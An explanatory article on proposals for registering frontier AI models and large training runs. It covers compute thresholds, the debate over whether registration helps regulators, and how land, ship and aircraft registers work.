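# Public registration of large AI training runs and frontier models

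## What it means to register an AI model or a training run

A register is an official record of identified things or people that a public body keeps under legal rules about who must enter what, and when. Most countries keep registers of land, companies and motor vehicles. Since 2023, some lawyers and policy researchers have argued that governments should also keep one for the largest AI systems. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), law and AI scholar Gillian Hadfield, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers confidentially report each such model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a national registry. Developers would not hand over the model itself, and the law would forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model.

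### Registration and its neighbours

Registration is a legal duty to have a current entry in a register, usually as a condition of acting lawfully. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines it similarly, as a requirement that a person, company, property or type of good be known to some government agency before it can lawfully take part in the life of a jurisdiction. For example, a car owner gives the motor-vehicle authority a name, an address and the car's identification number, and may use the road while the entry is current. The clerk checks that the form is complete but does not decide whether the owner should have a car.

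A notification is a one-way report to an authority. For example, a doctor who finds a case of measles fulfills the duty to notify by reporting it to the health authority. The report by itself does not create a register entry that someone must keep up to date, nor does it grant permission.

A licence is a permission that an authority may refuse on the merits. A person needs one to drive a car, and an examiner can refuse it to anyone who fails the test, even if their application is complete.

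Disclosure means sharing information, whoever receives it. A transparency report discloses information to the public, as when a water company publishes last year's test results. Publishing the results does not put the company in any official record.

A lender's filing looks most like registration but serves a quite different purpose. When a bank lends a bakery money against its oven, the bank files a notice in a public register of secured loans (loans backed by particular goods) so that other lenders can find out that the oven already backs a debt. The notice doesn't permit the bakery to bake or prove that the bakery owns the oven.

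People who write about registration use the words "registration" and "licensing" loosely. Hadfield lists law and medicine among the occupations that require registration, but *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a long design proposal that Hadfield co-wrote, gives both as examples of licensing. The short 2023 article lists securities brokers under both terms. A more useful test than the label is whether the authority may refuse an applicant whose paperwork is in order. McKernon and colleagues think it should not be able to. Their registry would have no licence conditions and no mandatory standards (rules about how a firm must act, which an authority can enforce after a product is on sale), because they think the methods for judging AI safety are still too immature to enforce.

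Hadfield's version of registration is closer to licensing than it first appears. To register, a developer would only have to submit a reasonably complete description, not pass a test. But officials could suspend a registration if serious enough risks came to light, and because commercial buyers would have to check for a valid entry, suspension would in effect take the model off the commercial market. McKernon and colleagues treat the power to take a failing product off the market as a mark of licensing. By that standard, her scheme becomes something like a licence once a model is registered. The 2023 article also proposed removing an entry if the developer lied in it, but that power alone would not make the scheme resemble licensing.

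### The jobs a register can do

It helps to ask what a particular register is for, because registers do at least six different jobs and few do them all.

One purpose of registration is to identify a thing, so that two people can be sure they mean the same one. A vehicle identification number does this for cars. McKernon and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical devices, which gives each device a unique identifier and records its model and version.

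Registration can also identify who is responsible for something. A company that registers must name an agent and an address where a claimant can deliver court papers. Hadfield notes that the claimant then does not need to track down the shareholders.

Land registers can prove title, or legally recognised ownership, which helps owners borrow against their land. Registers can also settle priority between lenders. If two banks have lent against the same oven, the order in which they filed usually decides which collects first.

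Registers also control entry to a market. Medieval guilds kept lists of members, and only those members could practise the trade in a town. Modern professions do much the same, and remove people from the list as a penalty for misconduct. The proposed ban on using unregistered AI models would control entry in a similar way.

The oldest use of a register may be to count what exists. Early states mapped plots of land and the people who owed tax on them. Hadfield describes how the Qin dynasty in China imposed legal surnames from the 4th century BCE, also to make the population visible to officials. She borrows James Scott's word for this, "legibility", which is the main thing she wants from a register of frontier models.

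A register that serves one of these purposes well often serves another badly. The British vehicle register names a car's keeper, who receives the speeding fines but need not be the owner. A register of secured loans would be a poor way to count ovens, because it omits any oven that doesn't back a loan. Lenders would also need to be able to read that register for it to be of use to them, whereas an authority can count things using a confidential file.

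Hadfield's two proposals for AI differ in this way. Her register of frontier models would be confidential, because it is meant to let government see what developers are building. Her other proposal covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks for a user, such as placing orders and signing contracts. She wants their identification to be public and traceable, so that a supplier with an unpaid bill can find out whom to sue.

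McKernon and colleagues would require a developer to register its legal name and contact details, a unique name for each version of the model, the version's market status, and facts about its size, training data, security and test results. These entries would identify models, show who is responsible for them, and allow them to be counted. A duty on business users to check for registration would also control entry to the market. None of these entries would prove who owns the model or show who has lent against it.

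Identification is the hardest part of registration to apply to AI. A manufacturer can stamp a number into a vehicle's chassis, but the model a developer names in a register is a file, which has no physical part to stamp.

### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which use a vast number of simple arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The network's behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The file that holds these numbers is also called the "weights", and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run or copy the model.

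A training run is the computation, from start to saved result, that produces a model's weights from data. For a language model the data is mostly text, which software splits into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. The network predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developer saves the weights after trillions of tokens. Programmers do not write the rules that the trained network follows, and Hadfield stresses that nobody can yet read those rules from the weights. A registrar who held the weights would therefore still not know what the model can do, which is one reason the proposals ask for descriptions and test results.

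After some smaller experiments comes the biggest run, called pre-training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe it as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Post-training follows. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pre-training but can greatly change the model's behaviour. McKernon and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which merely continued whatever text a user typed until fine-tuning on human feedback turned it into a conversational system in ChatGPT.

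According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. This last technique can raise performance without changing the model's weights, so a description that was accurate when the developer saved the file can be out of date a year later.

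The developer then decides whether and how to release the model. If it offers access through an interface (an API), the weights stay on servers it controls. Users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can change or withdraw the model. If it releases the weights openly, anybody can download and fine-tune them, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, an experiment in which researchers easily undid the fine-tuning that had made Meta's open-weight Llama 2 harmless.

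A law could therefore require someone to register any of three things: a developer, a training run or a model. An entry for a developer names a company, and New York's new duty requires this kind of entry. An entry for a training run describes a computation and can exist before there is any model. An entry for a model describes a saved result, and one project can produce many of them. "GPT-3" was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, the largest 1,400 times the size of the smallest, and only some of the eight ever became available to the public. McKernon and colleagues counted at least fifty models under that name by 2024.

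### Measuring a training run

Laws that single out the largest runs mostly do so by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a standard language model there is a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four.

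Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 3.6 times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in New York's and California's laws. With the same number of parameters, the developer would cross the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and the state threshold after about 42 trillion. The example is realistic, since later versions of *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) list Meta's Llama 3.1 at 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts GPT-3's training at 3.14 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the total in this example.

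It is easy to put the wrong value into the formula for either input. D is the amount of text the model is trained on, counting repeats, which may differ from the size of the collection. In a European Commission example, 61 billion tokens used 164 times count as about 10 trillion. For GPT-3, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 300 billion tokens, while McKernon and colleagues give 499 billion. The larger figure is the size of the collection, and using it would overstate GPT-3's compute by two thirds.

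P causes bigger errors. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, so P should count only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this calculation for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, or about an eighth of the European threshold. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give 4.1 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

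A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. For Llama 3.1, the survey that lists the model's size also gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The European Commission's worked example for that chip assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and that the chip achieves 50% of that peak. With those values, the hardware method gives about 5.5 × 10^25 operations, half as much again as the formula. The assumed 50% is the most likely reason for the gap, since the two results match at about 33%. Both results fall between the European and American thresholds, so the gap doesn't change which threshold the model crosses. But it is wider than the 30% error that the Commission allows in a developer's estimate, and it could determine whether a run close to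 a threshold is counted as above or below it.

Both calculations still require a rule for which computation to include. The Commission generally counts any compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data (training examples written by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety tests do not count, nor do failed experiments that contribute only to the staff's knowledge. In distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another, the Commission also excludes the compute used to train the parent model. A small model can therefore gain abilities from a much larger one without its reported figure including the compute used to train the larger model.

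## The case for registering frontier models and the case against it

Supporters of a register of frontier models argue that governments cannot regulate AI well because they cannot see what developers are building. They add that developers can disclose facts they already hold at little cost, and that a government can set up a register before people agree on how dangerous the models are. Hadfield and colleagues made this argument in 2023, McKernon and colleagues turned it into a detailed design in 2024, and Hadfield restated it in 2026 with a fuller account of why frontier models are hard for a state to observe.

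The claims about visibility, regulation and cost are empirical, so evidence could disprove them. The claim about timing is mostly a judgement about how to act while experts disagree, although it also relies on a prediction that a simple register won't turn into something more burdensome.

The most detailed criticism is in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article on whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could work in practice. Cuéllar co-wrote both this article and the 2023 proposal. Guha and colleagues accept that registration can fill gaps in what regulators know, but their main doubt is whether governments would run a register well.

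### What governments can and cannot see

In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues wrote that policymakers knew only what AI companies had chosen to tell them. Each company knew about its own models but could only guess about its rivals'.

Firms in most industries keep secrets, but Hadfield argues for treating AI differently because regulators have other ways to learn about most products. They can buy a car, crash it and take it apart, and they can use public physics and engineering to predict how a design change would affect it. Patent law also makes inventors publish how their inventions work. These methods mostly fail for frontier models. No established science predicts what a new model will be able to do, developers protect their training methods as trade secrets, and universities can't afford to reproduce the largest training runs.

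Buying access to a model doesn't solve the problem. An outside tester can check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm in reply to a fixed list of prompts, but not how often real users send such prompts, and will struggle to tell whether the developer has changed the model since the test. Open weights give outsiders more information, but McKernon and colleagues point out that Meta released the weights of Llama 3 without its training data or training code.

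The obvious objection is that developers already publish a great deal. Many release a system card with each new model, describing its abilities, its known limits and the safety tests they ran. Some also publish a safety framework, which sets out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe the information they want governments to have, and acknowledge that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini already reported some of it.

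Governments have also obtained information by asking for it. Kolt and colleagues note that the UK government asked several leading AI companies for details of their safety practices and then published them. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, describes a June 2026 US executive order that creates a voluntary framework for frontier developers to share models with federal evaluators.

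Defenders of a register can reply that a developer may leave whatever it likes out of a voluntary document. McKernon and colleagues ran into this problem when proposing size thresholds for their register. They had to rely on an outside estimate of the compute used to train Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and they could not find out how many active parameters some models have, which the compute formula requires.

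Developers can also choose which tests to describe after they have seen the results. Guha and colleagues suggest adapting the medical practice of registering clinical trials. The law could require developers to register their safety tests before release, including the datasets and the measures of success, which would make it harder to omit an unfavorable result unnoticed.

These examples show gaps in voluntary disclosure, but not how large the gaps are across the industry today. They support the claim that governments can see quite a lot but can't count on getting any particular fact, in a comparable form, from every developer. This claim is narrower than the one in the 2023 article.

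A mandatory register would help with that for models on the market, but less for models still in development, because McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before a model's public release. Kolt and colleagues would also have developers report current and upcoming training runs.

### Would better information lead to better rules?

Hadfield's case for registration begins with a disagreement among scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think AI poses existential risks that governments should act on immediately. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks these worries are ridiculous and that regulation would hold back innovation for no good reason. Officials have little evidence of their own for judging who is right. If every developer had to file a description of its models, officials could see across the whole industry, which no single company can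 do. When one developer reported a dangerous ability, officials could ask whether the others had tested for it.

A register would also help with more routine work. Suppose two hospitals each report that an AI system gave dangerous advice. Guha and colleagues note that regulators need to know whether such reports concern the same model, which developer to contact, and whether the model is still current. A register would give everyone common names for models.

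It is harder to show that governments have regulated badly because they lacked information. Kolt and colleagues say that regulators have often been caught off guard, citing the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address general-purpose models. But the first draft dates from 2021, a year after OpenAI published GPT-3. Lawmakers could have known that such models existed, so a register might not have changed the draft.

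Registration can also collect information that doesn't help solve the problem it is meant to address. Some people want to register language models to stop terrorists from using them to make biological weapons. Guha and colleagues point out that much of the relevant knowledge is already available from search engines and public libraries, and that a government might do better to restrict the materials a weapon requires. They advise regulators to ask first whether a lack of information is what is preventing a useful rule.

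Hadfield doesn't claim that her register would identify the dangerous models. She and her co-authors set the original threshold just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the state's knowledge of models ended there. They did not assume that risk began at that point. This answers the complaint that size is a poor measure of danger, but officials would still have to work out which registered models deserved attention.

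An agency has to check that what developers file is accurate, and it might not have the staff to do so. Guha and colleagues think that some claims about AI models would take an in-depth audit to verify. They cite clinical trials as a warning. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results in a federal database. One study of a sample of trials found that almost 55% violated the reporting rules, even though late reporting could cost a sponsor thousands of dollars a day. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health had avoided punishing anyone.

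The same problem could arise with AI when developers report training compute. McKernon and colleagues want each developer's figure to fall within 10% of an independent assessment. The two estimates for Llama 3.1 differed by half, so an official with only the published facts could not tell whether a filed figure met that standard. The official would need the developer's records of how efficiently the chips ran.

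The number of filings is a smaller worry. Guha and colleagues mention that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had more than 120,000 models, and that registering even a small fraction of them could overwhelm a registry. That would matter if the threshold for registration were low. But a registry limited to frontier models would be short, because only a handful of companies could build them when McKernon and colleagues wrote.

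Supporters reply to the staffing objection that a government would acquire expertise by running a register. Hadfield hopes the registry's staff would become the core of any later AI agency. McKernon and colleagues want the government to do the work itself because they think outsourcing it would delay the growth of that expertise. They also warn of conflicts of interest, citing the role of private credit ratings in the 2008 financial crisis.

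This reply is somewhat circular, because from its first day a registry needs people who understand the filings. Kolt and colleagues say that any government body receiving such reports would need secure storage, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to act. They concede that governments do not yet have all of these, and that developing them will take significant time and talent.

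A duty to register can change how firms behave. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after the government required them to register, and they think AI developers might similarly improve their internal checks. Hadfield expects that companies would keep better track of what they are building if they had to describe their models.

The clinical-trial and hedge-fund precedents support different conclusions, and neither closely matches AI. Investors can eventually compare a hedge fund's reported returns with the money they get back, but nobody outside an AI company may ever be able to check its account of a safety test. This makes the clinical-trial record the more worrying precedent, at least for the parts of a filing that officials can't verify.

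### What developers would report, and what it would cost

Whether registration is a small burden depends on what developers have to report. McKernon and colleagues tried to limit their list to information that developers already have and officials would find useful. Their detailed recommendations cover the following fields.

| Field | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal and trade names, registration or tax number, legal structure, address, contact details for routine and emergency use |
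| Model | Name of the model family, a unique name for each version, market status, date of release |
| Openness | Licence terms; whether users have access to the weights, training data or source code |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%; average number of active parameters |
| Training compute | Total operations, including fine-tuning and retraining, to within 10% |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%; types of data, chosen from a list (for example text, labelled images of people, or genetic data) |
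| Architecture | General type of design, number and types of layers, major departures from standard designs, kinds of input and output |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity of the clusters used; whether the model runs on the developer's own machines or in the cloud, and whose cloud |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, source code, training data and personal information |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of any tests the developer has run |
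| Functions | A few sentences on what the model does, its main purposes and any major alternative uses; links to public documentation |
| Monitoring after release | Safety indicators the developer tracks, the levels that trigger a response, and what the response is |

Several of these fields would contain less information than an investigator might want. Developers would have to report the safety tests they had run, but would not have to run any particular test. They would leave out the locations of their data centres, since a saboteur could use them, and would describe a model's architecture too broadly for a rival to copy it.

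The proposals differ on whether developers should disclose the sources of their training data. The summary of the 2024 report lists data sources among the fields to collect, but the detailed recommendation leaves them out because companies treat them as a competitive advantage and fear lawsuits over copyrighted or private material. Hadfield's 2026 version includes them again. The claim that registration would burden developers little looks weakest for this field, because disclosing data sources to the government may harm a developer even when it already has the information on hand.

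Developers would have to confirm or update their entries twice a year. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed quarterly reports in September 2024. McKernon and colleagues thought that quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers without telling officials much more about safety, while a gap of a year or longer would leave entries out of date. To spare developers a full filing for every minor version, they would require one only if a new version exceeded the best models in its family by a set margin, such as 20% more compute, or came out long after the family's first registration.

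Kolt and colleagues list several documents, including model cards and data sheets, in which developers already record information about their models. A developer that keeps good records could copy much of a registry entry from these. However, none of the three registry proposals includes a cost estimate, so the claim that registration would cost little is based on what the forms contain.

Guha and colleagues object that onerous registration would concentrate development in large organisations, because a small firm has fewer people to handle the paperwork. Their evidence is that when an executive order told US federal agencies to list their own uses of AI, large agencies managed it more easily than small ones. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short summary of their article, they warn that licensing could leave a few well-resourced companies with most of the market,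 and say that many of their concerns about licensing also apply to registration.

How much the cost of filing matters depends on the size of the training run. If a filing costs $100,000 to prepare and a training run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million, the filing adds 0.2% to the cost, which would not keep any company out of the market. But McKernon and colleagues would also register models trained mainly on certain high-risk material, such as biological sequences, if training used at least 10^23 operations. At the same price per operation, a run of that size would cost about $50,000, half as much as the filing.

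So the objection is weak against a register of frontier models but quite strong against the lower threshold for specialised ones. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on developers of specialised models with a shorter form. US securities law already has similarly lighter requirements for smaller companies.

Registration is meant to inform the government, but it could also leave everyone knowing less about large models. Guha and colleagues argue that much of what people know about them comes from independent researchers and open-source projects. Registration could slow their work. A high threshold would protect most of them for now, but anyone lowering it later would have to take this risk into account.

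### Registering before anyone agrees on the danger

Hadfield thinks a government can require registration without first deciding whether Bengio or LeCun is right. A developer would only have to describe its model, so officials wouldn't need a theory of what safety requires. Information from the filings could then help settle the disagreement.

This is also why McKernon and colleagues exclude licensing and mandatory standards, which they think suit mature industries where people already know how to reduce the risks. A test might show that a model fails to give instructions for one known weapon, but no set of tests can yet show that the model is safe in general. A licensing office would therefore have to enforce rules whose effects it didn't understand. Licensing would also cost both sides more than a register, delay the release of models and provoke industry resistance.

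Critics doubt that a register would stay this simple, and the proposals give them some grounds. Hadfield and colleagues called registration "an important foundational step" towards licensing if policymakers later see a need for it, such as for models that help run the power grid. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list measures it could make possible, including licences, compulsory off-switches, limits on who may use the most powerful models, and government audits of AI companies.

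Some registers already work like licensing schemes. Guha and colleagues give the example of pesticides, which manufacturers must "register" with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency weighs the costs and benefits of a pesticide's use before it approves the registration. A government can also add stricter rules to a basic register, as with medical devices. Every manufacturer registers and lists its devices, and those that make higher-risk devices may also face inspections and need approval before they can sell them. In AI, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed combining registration and licensing under a single oversight body.

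These cases show that a register can come with a power to refuse. They don't show how often a register that starts without that power gains it later, as critics predict. Political pressure can also work against licensing. According to the Hoover Institution paper, the June 2026 executive order expressly says it does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance before release. President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. Reporting duties don't always grow either. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to tell the government about very large training runs, and the Trump administration repealed it in January 2025.

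If the filings revealed a serious danger, expanding registration into licensing might be justified, and having a register could let the government act sooner. The objection is more convincing if officials could tighten the scheme without that evidence or without going back to the legislature. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the registry to accept every complete and truthful entry, though the suspension power Hadfield wants would weaken that protection.

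A register without safety standards may also give people false reassurance. McKernon and colleagues warn of this danger with safety tests, because the public may believe a model is safe when it passed a test that could not have detected the problem. Yet they also propose that registered developers receive a certificate and a logo to show their customers, and they compare the logo to the padlock that web browsers display beside a secure site. The padlock shows only that the connection is secure, so a dishonest shop can have one too. Similarly, a developer could earn the AI logo by accurately describing a dangerous model.

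None of these writers offers evidence on how buyers would interpret such a logo. The 2024 proposal includes a safer alternative, a public page where buyers can check whether a model has an entry. A plain statement that the developer has filed the required information, and that nobody has approved the model, would give buyers what the law requires with less risk of misleading them.

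## How registers of land, ships and aircraft work

How far a buyer can trust a register depends on the law behind it. For example, countries keep track of who owns land in two quite different ways.

### Land: recording deeds or registering title

In most of the United States, a public office keeps copies of deeds, the documents by which one owner transfers land to another. Suppose Alice sells her house to Ben. They sign a deed and Ben takes it to the county recorder, who checks that the form is in order, copies the deed and indexes it under both names. The recorder doesn't investigate whether Alice owned the house. Ben has to find that out before he pays, usually by hiring someone to trace the recorded deeds back through earlier owners and look for unpaid mortgages.

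Recording protects Ben against later buyers. If Alice sells the house again to Carol, Ben keeps it, because Carol could have found his deed. If Ben hadn't recorded his deed and Carol had bought the house without knowing about the earlier sale, she would win in many states. Other states would also require her to record her deed before he recorded his. But recording doesn't fix an invalid deed. If somebody forged Alice's signature, Ben doesn't own the house, even if he recorded the deed immediately. American buyers often take out title insurance for this reason.

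England and Wales register ownership itself. Under the Land Registration Act 2002, someone who buys registered land becomes its legal owner only when the registry enters the buyer's name. Each entry has a title number, a description that refers to a plan, the owner's name, and a list of mortgages and many other rights over the property. A buyer can rely on the current entry without tracing the history of ownership. The person named in the entry is the legal owner even if the transfer was forged. A court or the registrar can sometimes correct such a mistake, and the registry compensates innocent people who lose money through the mistake or its correction. Robert Torrens introduced a similar system in South Australia in 1858.

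A house buyer in England still has to visit the property because some rights bind the buyer without appearing in the register. These include most leases of seven years or less and some rights of people who live there. The title plan usually shows only the general position of a boundary, so it may not settle a dispute about a fence.

The AI registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would be more like the American recorder than the English registry, because the government would not compensate a hospital that relied on a false filing.

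Land is easy to identify because it does not move. An owner can replace the house without changing the title number. If the owner sells half the garden, the registry can easily move that half from the old title to a new one, and the two titles together still cover the original plot.

### Ships: one flag at a time

Registration records a ship's owner and gives the ship a nationality. No state has sovereignty over the high seas, so the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes each ship there subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies.

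Article 91 lets each state decide which ships it will register, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Under Article 92, a ship may sail under one flag only, and on the high seas it is normally subject only to that state's jurisdiction. It can't change flags during a voyage unless its ownership or registry really changes. A ship that switches between two flags as it suits the owner can't claim either nationality, and other states may treat it as stateless. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, explains that dual nationality would create conflicts between laws and could let a ship escape every state's jurisdiction.

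Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a flag state to keep a register of the names and particulars of its ships, except for some small ones, and to control how its ships operate. The charity Human Rights at Sea (2021) has accused some flag states of ignoring this duty.

Neither the convention nor any other binding treaty lays down how registration should work, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. A 1986 treaty was supposed to, but it needed 40 member states with more than a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect, and only fifteen had joined by March 2020. Some countries therefore accept only ships with local owners or crews, while others register foreign-owned ships too.

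There is at least an agreed account of good practice. Suppose a shipowner wants to move a cargo ship from the Maltese register to the Norwegian one. Under IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026), which are voluntary, the Norwegian registry should do the following:

1. Check the company records and identity documents of the owner.
2. Compare the ship's identification number, former names, builder and dimensions with existing records.
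3. Screen the owner, managers and lenders against sanctions lists.
4. Obtain proof that Malta has deleted the ship from its register before registering it permanently.
5. Issue a certificate that stays on board.

The fourth step applies the one-flag rule. If the owner needs to sail sooner, Norway can register the ship provisionally after receiving a Maltese certificate that shows who owns the ship and that it is free of mortgages and similar claims.

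A ship registry can also work partly like a licensing office. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2019), the UK registry accepts a ship only once it is satisfied with the ship's condition and operation and with the manager's ability to run it well.

### The ship's permanent number

A ship's name and flag can both change, so neither reliably identifies it. Since 1996, larger ships have had to carry a permanent number, consisting of the letters "IMO" and seven digits. The current rules, which IMO (2025) adopted in December 2025, require a number for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume) and cargo ships of at least 300. Many smaller ships can have one voluntarily.

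IMO's *Implementation of resolution A.1215(34)* (2026) confirms that the number stays the same when the ship changes flag, name, owner or type, and is never given to another ship. The number also makes double registration detectable. If two states register the same ship, the central database lists its status as "unknown" and leaves it out of both states' tonnage.

The number must appear on the ship's certificates and on the ship itself, on either the hull or the structure above it. Passenger ships should also carry it on a horizontal surface, readable from the air. IMO also calls for a marking inside the ship.

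The seventh digit guards against typing errors. To calculate it, a clerk multiplies the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and adds up the results. The last digit of the total should match the seventh digit. For the tanker *Pedrot*, number 9177686, the sum is:

63 + 6 + 35 + 28 + 18 + 16 = 166

The total ends in 6, as it should. This check catches most typing errors, but it can't show whether the number belongs to the ship using it.

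### Mortgages and borrowed flags

A bank that lends against a ship wants its claim to remain valid when the ship sails abroad. In Britain, the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 lets the bank register its mortgage. Registered mortgages rank in the order they were registered, regardless of when they were signed. Some other claims, such as a crew's unpaid wages, can still rank ahead of them.

Tettenborn (2025) found in *English conflicts law at sea* that English courts consistently recognise a mortgage on a foreign ship if it is valid under the law of the ship's registry, wherever the ship was when the owner granted the mortgage. A lender that skipped the registry's formalities will normally lose in court.

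Ownership is less certain. Tettenborn describes a register entry as compelling evidence of who owns a ship, but a court can find that someone else does. The law of the place where the ship lies can matter too. After a collision, salvors towed the Dutch-registered *WD Fairway* to Thailand. The insurers paid for a total loss and claimed the wreck, but the owners sold it to an associated company. An English judge held in 2009 that Thai law governed the sale because the wreck was in Thailand, even though the ship was registered in the Netherlands. Thai law gave the buyer clear title, so the sale could defeat the insurers' claim.

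A ship is sometimes on two registers at once, for different purposes. In a bareboat charter, an owner leases out a ship without a crew, and the customer takes full control of it. The customer may want the ship to fly its own country's flag during the lease. The state where the ship is already registered then suspends the ship's right to its flag, and the customer's state registers the ship temporarily. Since March 2019 the UK registry has been able to suspend an entry in this way and resume it when the charter ends. When Britain is the state registering the ship temporarily, the 1995 Act leaves questions about title and mortgages to the law of the original register, so the bank keeps its security while the ship flies the British flag.

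The two entries don't break the one-flag rule, because the ship has only one active nationality. The failed 1986 treaty, which the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide reproduces, similarly banned double registration except for bareboat charters.

### Aircraft: the mark on the tail

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation, has a short set of rules on registration:

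- Article 17: an aircraft has the nationality of the state where its owner has registered it.
- Article 18: it can't have a valid registration in more than one state, but its registration can move from one state to another.
- Article 19: each state's own law governs registration and transfers.
- Article 20: an aircraft on an international flight must display its nationality and registration marks.
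- Article 21: each state must supply information about the registration and ownership of a particular aircraft when another member state asks for it.

Under Article 21, if an investigator in Kenya finds a wreck with Canadian marks, they can ask Canada who owned the aircraft without needing access to the whole Canadian register.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps the aircraft register. Each aircraft's mark begins with N, followed by up to five more characters, as in N123AB. To register an aircraft, the owner files an application and a bill of sale or other evidence of ownership. The owner must also belong to an eligible group, such as US citizens, permanent residents or certain companies. The register held 294,221 aircraft in 2018, according to *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability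 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The FAA's aircraft register lists owners, not operators. If an owner leases a jet to a charter company, the owner has to keep track of who is flying it and where, and the FAA expects some owners to answer questions about this within five business days. An AI registry would also have to choose whom to list when one company builds a model and another runs it.

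A register becomes less accurate if owners sell or scrap aircraft without reporting it. In 2010, the FAA began requiring owners to renew their registrations every three years, partly to improve the accuracy of its data. A rule that took effect in January 2023 lengthened the period to seven years. This saves owners some paperwork, but a wrong address can now stay in the register for more than twice as long.

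### When two lenders claim the same aircraft

An entry in the American aircraft register isn't proof of ownership. Aircraft may also move between countries, which makes a national register an awkward place to look for debts secured on them. The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol therefore created an online International Registry. Lenders, lessors, and sellers who keep title until the buyer has paid can register their interests there, and anyone can search it.

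The system covers only fairly large equipment:

| Equipment | Minimum size |
|---|---|
| Airframe (the aircraft without its engines) | Certified to carry at least eight people including crew, or more than 2,750 kg of goods |
| Helicopter | Certified to carry at least five people including crew, or more than 450 kg of goods |
| Jet engine | 1,750 pounds of thrust |
| Other turbine or piston engine | 550 horsepower at take-off |

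The system therefore covers most airliners and business jets but not four-seat training aircraft. It also excludes aircraft in military, customs or police service.

Under the basic priority rule in Article 29, a registered interest ranks ahead of any interest registered later and any unregistered interest. It doesn't matter which lender signed a contract first, or whether the winning lender knew about the other loan. A rule that depended on knowledge would lead to arguments about who had told whom.

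Suppose an airline borrows $25 million from Northbank on 3 March and offers an airliner as security. Northbank doesn't register. On 10 March the airline borrows $20 million from Southbank against the same aircraft, and Southbank registers its interest that afternoon. Northbank finally registers on 12 March. The airline then stops paying, and the aircraft sells for $30 million. Ignoring interest and costs, the lenders receive:

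- Southbank: $20 million, its whole loan.
- Northbank: the remaining $10 million, which leaves it $15 million short.

If Northbank had registered on 3 March, it would have received its full $25 million and Southbank only $5 million.

The lenders also have to list the right equipment, because the treaty treats engines as separate objects. Airlines often swap engines between aircraft, and an engine stays subject to its own registered interests wherever it is installed. Suppose Southbank had registered only against the airframe, and the airframe sold for $18 million and the engines for $12 million. Northbank's later registration covered everything, so Northbank would rank first on the engines and get $12 million, while Southbank would get $18 million.

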